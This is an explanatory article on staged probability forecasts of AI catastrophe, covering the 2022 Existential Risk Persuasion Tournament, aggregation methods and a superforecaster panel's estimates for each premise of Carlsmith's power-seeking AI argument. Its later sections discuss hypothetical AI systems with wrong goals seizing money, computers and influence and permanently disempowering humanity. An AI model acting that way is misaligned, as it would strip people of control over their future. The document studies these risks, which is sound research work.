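# Stage-by-stage forecasts of AI catastrophe by superforecasters, domain experts and forecasting teams

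## What a staged forecast is and who has made them

In a staged forecast, a forecaster estimates the probability of each step toward an outcome, then combines those estimates into a probability for the outcome itself. For AI catastrophe, the steps might run from someone building a very capable system, through that system acting against people's wishes, to people failing to stop it. Since 2022, several groups have collected such estimates from superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, and from domain experts, who know a lot about AI or catastrophic risk but usually have no forecasting record.

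### Why split the question

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which set out the plan for much of the later work, describes the resulting problem. Questions that resolve soon are easy to check but may have little to do with the final disaster, while the questions policymakers care about may take decades to resolve.

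Breaking the distant outcome into nearer events partly solves the problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from climate change. Someone who wants to know whether warming will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100 could first ask what the average global temperature will be in 2040. The answer won't settle the larger question, but it should change a sensible person's estimate, and it will be known sixty years sooner.

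The other reason to split a forecast into stages is to show where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%. They may disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether it would turn on people, or whether it could kill everyone if it tried. The two totals alone don't show which. For a long time, even totals were scarce. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez points out that a person who calls AI risk "high" might mean 2% or 40%. Karger, an economist who helped run several of the projects, recalls finding individual authors' guesses and a hasty conference survey, but no systematic attempt to ask many people about all the main risks at once.

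### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The probability of B on the assumption that A has happened is a conditional probability, written P(B|A). The chance that both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Add a third event and the same reasoning gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Here is an invented case. A forecaster, call her Ana, considers three steps:

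- A: by 2070 a company builds an AI that can run a large business without human help. Ana says 60%.
- B: given A, such a system tries on a large scale to seize money or computers that nobody gave it. Ana says 30%.
- C: given A and B, people fail to stop it and lose control for good. Ana says 5%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Out of a thousand possible futures, there are 400 in which no company builds the system. In another 420, a company builds it but it never tries to grab resources. In 171 it does try and people stop it, and in the remaining nine they fail to stop it.

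Ben gives 60%, 30% and 50%. His total is 9%, ten times Ana's, and the whole gap comes from step C. Chloe gives 6%, 30% and 50%, so her total is 0.9%, the same as Ana's. But Chloe thinks the technology is unlikely to arrive and very dangerous if it does, while Ana thinks it will probably arrive and that people would almost certainly cope. If a company built the system tomorrow, Ana's estimate would rise to 1.5% and Chloe's to 15%, a difference nobody could have predicted from their totals alone.

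The condition in each step is easy to forget. Ana has to give her 5% on the assumption that very capable AI exists and has already begun seizing resources. If she pictures today's software instead, she has answered a different question, and the product of her estimates is worthless. Her 0.9% also covers only one route. An AI could help terrorists kill everyone without seizing anything for itself, and the probability of that would have to be added.

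Some staged forecasts get round the second problem by letting the outcome happen whether or not the earlier event does. If W is a warning sign and U the final outcome, then

P(U) = P(W) × P(U|W) + P(not W) × P(U|not W)

Say a forecaster gives the warning sign a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.8% plus 0.4%, or 1.2%. McCaslin and colleagues built their "conditional trees" on this pattern. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the plain chain, with six premises, in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

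### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest run by IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, which funded five university groups between 2011 and 2015 to predict hundreds of world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, was co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and gathered forecasts from volunteers around the world. Some of its members later described the rules in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The organisers ranked the groups by Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then occurs scores 0.08, made up of 0.04 for the "yes" and 0.04 for the "no". Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. According to *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), the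 project drew on about 5,000 volunteers, and the superforecasters were the most consistently accurate 2%.

That record is better than most pundits can show, but it covers short-range questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* quotes one about whether the Turkish government would free the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. AI Impacts says in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the questions were generally about events more than a month and less than a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock and Karger run with Josh Rosenberg, refers to accuracy "over short time horizons" in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A reader of the full study replied there that this means zero to two years. A forecast for 2100 is far outside that range.

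A second gap concerns the size of the numbers. Karger told Rodriguez that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The Brier score also barely separates forecasts near zero. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0002 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000002. That difference is about five hundred times smaller than the difference between saying 70% and saying 80% about an event that does happen. An excellent Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which is an enormous difference when the risk is human extinction.

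Domain experts, by contrast, know the technology or the risk, but few have had their probabilities scored. Little evidence compares the two groups over long periods. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, found one survey on the effects of development programmes two to nine years on, in which superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the ranges where the results would fall. Clancy seems about right in counting this slightly in the superforecasters' favour while admitting that it is very different from forecasting catastrophe over a century.

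The labels "superforecaster" and "expert" also overlap. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and certifies superforecasters, listed some of the superforecasters on its AI panel as AI experts too. One of the eight "superforecasters" who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues was not certified but had a comparable record.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Karger remembers that earlier writing used "AI risk" to mean anything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. Before their 2022 tournament, Karger and the other organisers spent about six months on definitions. The most important ones follow.

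The tournament defined *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* as a fall in the human population below 5,000. McCaslin and colleagues adopted the definition of extinction, along with a test for attributing deaths to AI. Under that test, the deaths must have been impossible or extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before.

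*Existential catastrophe* broadly means extinction or some permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but each study defines it differently. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a very narrow definition that includes only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

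*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people lose it. Carlsmith calls people's loss of control *disempowerment*, and treats whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate question. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) describes that question as largely a matter of ethics, so forecasting skill may not be enough to settle it.

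These outcomes can occur separately. If AI systems ruled a prosperous world of eight billion people who no longer had any say in how it was run, that would be a takeover, but Rosenberg and colleagues would not count it as an existential catastrophe. A terrorist group could also cause extinction without any takeover by using AI to design a plague that killed everyone.

Differences in dates and conditions make forecasts just as hard to compare. The forecasting team Samotsvety answered two questions in the same survey. One asked for the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by 2100, excluding worlds where another catastrophe strikes before AI becomes capable enough. The other asked for the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, given that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that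 could transform the economy as much as a cheap substitute for all human labour would.

Suppose a forecaster answers 20% to the first question and 30% to the second. If she thinks AGI by 2070 is 50% likely, that route contributes 15 percentage points to her overall risk. To compare this with her 20%, she would still have to add the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070, then subtract the risk of catastrophes caused by human misuse and of those that come after 2100. She hasn't given those figures, so an outsider can check little more than whether, on the same definition, her probability for "by 2100" is at least as high as her probability for "by 2070".

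### Turning many forecasts into one

Each group also has to combine its members' answers into one headline number. The *median* is the middle answer when they are sorted, and the *mean* is the ordinary average. To get the *geometric mean of odds*, the group converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

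With forecasts as spread out as these tend to be, the choice matters a great deal. Take five invented answers, then change one at a time:

| Five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| The same, but the highest is 90% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| The same as the first row, but the lowest is 0.0001% | 2% | 12.6% | 0.7% |

One very worried forecaster can raise the mean a lot, while a very dismissive one barely changes it but can cut the geometric mean to a quarter of its value. Neither has much effect on the median, so using it protects against careless answers but also discards whatever the extreme forecasters knew. None of the three is always the right choice. The mean is appropriate if each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability, but it is a bad choice if the extreme forecasts are mostly noise.

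Samotsvety dropped the highest and the lowest answer and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest, which gives 2.8% in every row above. Good Judgment took the median of all forecasters' latest forecasts. FRI's headline figures are also medians.

### Who ran the projects, and who paid

FRI is a research group that develops forecasting methods and studies long-range risks. Its *About FRI* page lists Tetlock as chief scientist. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of its certified superforecasters. Samotsvety is a small team that began on a public forecasting platform, then invited people with strong records elsewhere and a few others through social connections.

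| Project | Forecasting period | Final outcome | Money or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Catastrophe and extinction, by 2100 and earlier dates | Open Philanthropy backed Tetlock's planning work, then FRI |
| Samotsvety's AI survey | 2022 | Takeover by 2100; existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 | The FTX Foundation asked for three of the five questions |
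| Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report | 2022 to May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | The FTX Future Fund started it; Open Philanthropy paid after FTX collapsed |
| FRI's adversarial collaboration | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI's conditional trees | May 2022–October 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | Open Philanthropy |

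FRI has since added a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that Longterm Wiki lists under its new name, Coefficient Giving, appears repeatedly in the last column. It employed Carlsmith when it gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to review his report. Its grants to FRI include $6.3 million for *Science of Forecasting*, $1.07 million for the *AI Progress Forecasting Panel* and $10.08 million in *General Support* (2025).

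There is no obvious reason for that money to have raised or lowered superforecasters' estimates, but it had more influence on who counted as an expert. Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism movement referred the concerned experts to Rosenberg and colleagues. McCaslin and colleagues began looking for interviewees through their funders' recommendations and their own contacts, and say they do not expect the resulting sample to represent AI experts in general. In these two studies, "domain expert" often means an expert already known to people who worry about AI risk.

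## The 2022 tournament and its questions about AI

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that also rewarded good arguments. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, disease and other topics, then tried to change one another's minds. Most of the AI risk questions were about the total risk, such as the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. A few other questions and a later survey make it possible to split that total roughly into the chance that very capable AI arrives and the danger if it does.

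### Who took part

In its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Philip Tetlock's research group proposed to team up superforecasters with specialists in AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. Williams describes the recruitment in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Good Judgment helped find the superforecasters, who had either earned the label in a 2015 study or come near the top of the company's later short-range contests. The organisers looked for experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk.

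Published accounts differ on how many of the 169 were superforecasters. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives the reverse. Williams must be right, because all 89 superforecasters filled in the entry survey, and Hadshar's table of AI risk forecasts, in a companion post, has answers from 88 of them.

Each subject had few experts. About 30 counted as AI experts and 14, including eight graduate students, as experts on biological risk. The experts also leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage of the full study that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Worry about AI catastrophe is common in the effective altruism movement.

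### From private forecast to team debate

Karger described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. In the first, everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third, they merged the teams, so the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update again.

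Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts during the tournament. Each team also kept a shared page with the best arguments for its median forecast, the best arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main remaining disagreements.

All participants had to forecast the main catastrophic and extinction risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each was also assigned a random selection from 45 other questions, mostly shorter-range, and could answer more. As a result, nearly everyone answered the question about AI-caused extinction, but some questions about AI progress have forecasts from only five AI experts.

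### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants that they would compete on accuracy and on the persuasiveness of their reasons. The organisers could easily reward accuracy on a question about 2024 once the outcome was known. For years after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants scored higher the closer those predictions came to the two groups' real answers. They could also earn a bonus for writing persuasive rationales.

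In an invented example, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction turns out to be 0.4% and the experts' 3%, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points. Dana thinks the risk is 20% but knows that few people agree with her. She predicts 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts, so her penalty is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. Erik thinks the risk is 0.3% and assumes that all sensible people think the same. He predicts 0.3% for both groups, so his penalty is 0.1² + 2.7² = 7.3. Dana's penalty is much smaller, even though her own forecast is fifty times the superforecasters' median.

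The argument for the method is that careful people with the same evidence should end up somewhere near the truth, so predicting their answers takes much the same work as predicting the world. That argument fails if the groups share a bias. A second weakness is that Dana's score depends only on what she predicts other people will say. This lets her state an unpopular view without penalty, but it also lets her enter a careless number. Hadshar points to some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also accurate over short periods, but whether that holds for forecasts about 2100 is unknown.

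### The risk estimates

These are the medians at the end of the tournament, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome caused by AI | Date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
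| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the forecast date gets further away. Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since superforecasters thought AI was almost harmless before 2030 but much more dangerous by the end of the century.

Extinction would almost certainly involve a catastrophe on the tournament's definition, so dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For 2100, this is 18% for superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25% for experts. The closeness of these figures suggests that most of the disagreement about 2100 is over whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The 2050 figures are much further apart, at 4% for superforecasters and 22% for experts. The calculation is crude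 because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other.

The smallest numbers in the table are not very reliable. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and people put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity to readers of its announcement, expected a weaker effect on experts, who mostly had views already, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of so large an effect would matter. The organisers had also listed earlier estimates of AI risk in the material for the question, several of them exactly 5%, which gave everyone the same number to start from.

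### When advanced AI arrives, and what happens then

The tournament did not ask how likely AI would be to cause human extinction if some earlier event occurred. It did ask when advanced AI would arrive. To count, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

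Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey, with no prizes and no team discussion. It covered AGI (again, roughly a cheap substitute for human labour) and "transformative AI", which it defined by world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts (number answering) |
|---|---|---|
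| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% (5) |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% (23) |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% (23) |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% (5) |
| The same growth question (survey) | 3% | 5% (23) |
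| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 (survey) | 1% | 6% (23) |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 (survey) | 3% | 7% (23) |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 1% | 3% (23) |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3% | 5% (23) |

Both groups were very unsure when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120 and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100, so the two overlap from 2035 to 2100. All these answers are now four years old. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of forecasters it covers has moved its dates earlier in recent years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on the tournament questions that have since resolved.

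Multiplying the survey answers gives a first idea of where the two groups disagree. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI and a 1% risk of extinction afterwards, which multiply to 0.13%. AI experts gave 20% and 6%, which multiply to 1.2%, about nine times as much. The experts' higher probability of AGI accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and their higher estimate of the risk afterwards accounts for a factor of six. With transformative AI as the milestone, the products are 0.04% and 0.45%. The experts' figure is then twelve times the superforecasters', with a factor of four from the chance that transformative AI arrives and a factor of three from the risk afterwards.

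If very capable AI means machines that can do people's jobs cheaply, the superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about whether it would be deadly. If it means AI that causes explosive economic growth, they disagree at least as much about whether such AI will arrive. Their estimates get closer with a later deadline. Given AGI by 2070, extending the date from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate but barely raises the experts'.

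The conditional questions were flawed because they did not specify a cause of extinction. They asked respondents to assume AGI by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction *caused by AI*, which were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, and concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate once they assumed AGI. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, and the median for experts across all fields was 6%. Taken literally, the survey answers would mean that assuming AGI did not change either group's estimate. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question was about AI, but we can't know how many did, and the claim that superforecasters quadrupled their estimate depends on their having read the question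 that way.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves. In the survey, the AI experts' median forecast gave 15% growth a 15% chance by 2070 but only a 5% chance by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make it less likely. If all 23 experts had been consistent, their medians would have been too. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with medians of 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

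One of the better-known findings concerns economic growth. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions, with AI experts at 25% and superforecasters at 2% to 3%, and he thought it was a key reason the groups differed on risk. The 25% came from five people, and when 23 AI experts answered the question in the survey, their median was 5%. Given the inconsistency just described, 5% isn't obviously the better number, but neither is reliable enough to support much of an explanation for the difference over risk.

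The superforecasters' views on AI progress were no more stable, as their different forecasts imply very different timelines for transformative AI. Hadshar fed their tournament forecasts into a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when someone could afford the computing power to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. With their forecasts, the model gives about a 20% chance that this is affordable by 2050, against 46% with Cotra's own inputs. By 2070 the chance is about 35%, roughly nine times what superforecasters gave when asked directly about transformative AI in the survey. Some of that difference comes from the definitions and from Cotra's other assumptions, which Hadshar did not change.

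### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that neither side materially moved the other. By the end, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI had shrunk by 38%, and the spread of their answers to the question about Bostrom had shrunk by 42%. Among AI experts, the spread of dates grew by 35% and the spread of Bostrom answers tripled, but only nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person changing their mind could have caused either increase.

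Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should end up closer together, so the lack of movement needs explaining. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will show whether they were wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short. This is weak support, because someone who sincerely believed that today's AI is safe and that later systems will be deadly would forecast the same way. Stronger support comes from their finding that the same participants overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

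That finding also matters for interpreting the reciprocal scores. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with the group as a whole:

| By 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
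| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The five best-scoring AI experts gave extinction a lower probability than the superforecasters' median. If forecasters who are better at predicting people are also better at predicting the world, that is a reason to prefer the lower numbers. Hadshar thinks this is plausible but stresses how little evidence there is.

There are good reasons to give these scores less weight. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's views from years of discussing forecasts in a fairly small community. Participants may also have scored well just because their views were typical. In the invented case above, Erik came within 0.1 points of the superforecasters' median just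 by assuming that they agreed with him. A worried participant who made the same assumption would have missed badly. Since most participants gave low estimates, this assumption alone could produce a link between high scores and low estimates, whatever the actual risk from AI.

### AI beside the other risks

The two groups also disagreed about other dangers. The expert figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens in the next table come from specialists in each field.

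| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, their disagreement was far larger on engineered pathogens and about the same on nuclear war. The pathogen figures are weaker evidence because they come from surveys without any debate, and only seven specialists completed the final one. The organisers kept those questions out of the main tournament for fear that discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Superforecasters gave a *catastrophe* from natural pathogens a slightly higher probability than the specialists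 did, at 1% against 0.85%.

Karger reasonably concludes from the last row of the table that experts don't exaggerate every small probability, because if they did, they would have exaggerated the risk from asteroids too. The two groups agree when there is a long record from which to calculate a rate.

Still, views about AI don't fully explain the disagreement. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. This could be because they see the world as generally fragile, or because experts were recruited through organisations devoted to existential risk.

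The groups differed less about how to divide resources among the risks. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to allocate an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put another risk first only once, when they were asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They gave the most to nuclear war, which they thought nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, though only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

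### What participants complained about

A reader of the full study noted that 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The reader suggested that experts who stay for months of argument about the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the expert median is too high, but nobody has tested this.

Several participants described their experience in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. They found many of the others' notes hasty, never got to know their dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and would have preferred groups of three to five. Another couldn't recall ever changing their mind in a comment thread and had wanted calls and live chat.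 A third wondered whether grouping people with others of their own kind had made them more stubborn.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than most of the others, thought the discussion had run its course after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The discussion was also spread over 59 questions, most of which he would have dropped to concentrate on a few, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree.

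These complaints make the failure to converge less surprising. If participants hardly read one another's arguments, their continued disagreement doesn't show that the arguments can't persuade. For this reason, FRI's next study had a small group focus only on AI risk for eight weeks.

Participants also said there were few specialists in machine learning. The organisers had sorted applicants by publications and work history, and someone can have a respectable record on AI risk without having trained a model. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't, and suspected that when people did change their minds, it was often "the blind leading the blind".

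## Superforecasters on each premise of the power-seeking argument

The tournament asked superforecasters how likely an AI disaster was, but asked little about the step at which they expected it to be averted. In 2022, Good Judgment gave a different panel of superforecasters Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, in which he assigns a probability to each of six steps to catastrophe. The panel gave its own probabilities for the same steps, which were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three and much lower for the last three.

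### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers one kind of disaster, in which people build AI systems that can plan, the systems' goals turn out to be wrong, and the systems gather money, computers and influence because these help with almost any goal. Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and assumes that all the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's probabilities are in brackets.

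1. *Timelines* (65%). It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems. These beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.
2. *Incentives* (80%). People have strong reasons to build them. Nobody has to want the dangerous feature for this to be true. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised tools, none of which plans anything, might do the same work.
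3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than to build ones that will, but that still look worth using. A system passes if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets, so monitoring and limits on its abilities can help. Carlsmith expects fully safe goals to be very hard to produce, but thinks ordinary testing would expose many faults before release.
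4. *High-impact failures* (65%). Some of these systems, once in use, seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to give people some warning, but also expects the less responsible developers to press on and others to feel pressure to follow.
5. *Disempowerment* (40%). The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost control.
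6. *Catastrophe* (95%). That loss of control is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes this to mean a drastic fall in the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that could happen without every premise being true, for example if someone built an APS system out of scientific curiosity despite having no strong incentive to. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

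### How the panel reached its numbers

The panel began with 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment listed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. In September 2022, working alone, each wrote a review of the report and gave a probability for every premise and for the whole argument. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added forecasts at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final update.

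| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel working alone, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, estimated directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the panel's median moved further from Carlsmith's estimate on all six premises, although its direct estimate for the whole argument moved closer. The team discussion may explain these changes, but so could the arrival of newcomers who already held different views. ChatGPT's release between the rounds could by itself have raised the figure for timelines.

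Open Philanthropy had also commissioned forecasts about AGI. The panel gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, it gave a 6% chance that, by 2200, loss of control over AGI would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future.

The forecasts of 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems by 2070 look odd together, but they can both be right, because the timelines premise requires only that someone could build an APS system at a bearable cost, and such a system need not be able to do every job. Carlsmith accepts this but questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. The 40% is also about three times the 13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for AGI by 2070 in their follow-up survey, and twice the 20% that its AI experts gave. Wording may explain some of these differences, but superforecasters'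 AGI forecasts evidently depend a good deal on which superforecasters someone asks, and when.

### Where the two chains separate

The next table multiplies the premises one at a time, using the panel's May 2023 medians.

| Product up to and including | Carlsmith | Panel | Panel compared with Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| Incentives | 52% | 72% | 1.4 times higher |
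| Alignment difficulty | 20.8% | 41.8% | 2 times higher |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 10.4% | 1.3 times lower |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.52% | 10 times lower |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 times lower |

The panel gives a 42% chance that the first half of the argument's premises will all hold by 2070, twice Carlsmith's estimate. These premises are that people will be able to build very capable planning systems, will have strong reasons to, and will find it much harder to make safe ones than dangerous ones that look fine. Neither dismissal of AI progress nor a belief that alignment is easy explains this panel's low total.

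After the first three premises, the panel's estimates are lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of 2.6 for high-impact failures, 8 for disempowerment and 2.4 for catastrophe. Together these factors would make the panel's overall estimate about 50 times lower, and disempowerment accounts for 53% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The panel's higher estimates on the first three premises halve the gap, which leaves its overall estimate 25 times lower.

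The size of the gap depends on multiplying medians. The panel's direct estimate of 1% is only five times lower than Carlsmith's 5%, because of how people answer staged questions in general. The share of the gap that comes from disempowerment varies less. Multiplying the panel's September 2022 medians gives 0.9%, only about six times lower than Carlsmith's figure, but disempowerment still accounts for 52% of the downward gap.

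If Carlsmith had adopted the panel's 5% for disempowerment and kept his other estimates, his total would have dropped from 5.1% to 0.6%. If he had adopted the panel's first three estimates and kept his own last three, his total would have doubled to 10.3%. Combining his first three estimates with the panel's last three gives 0.1%.

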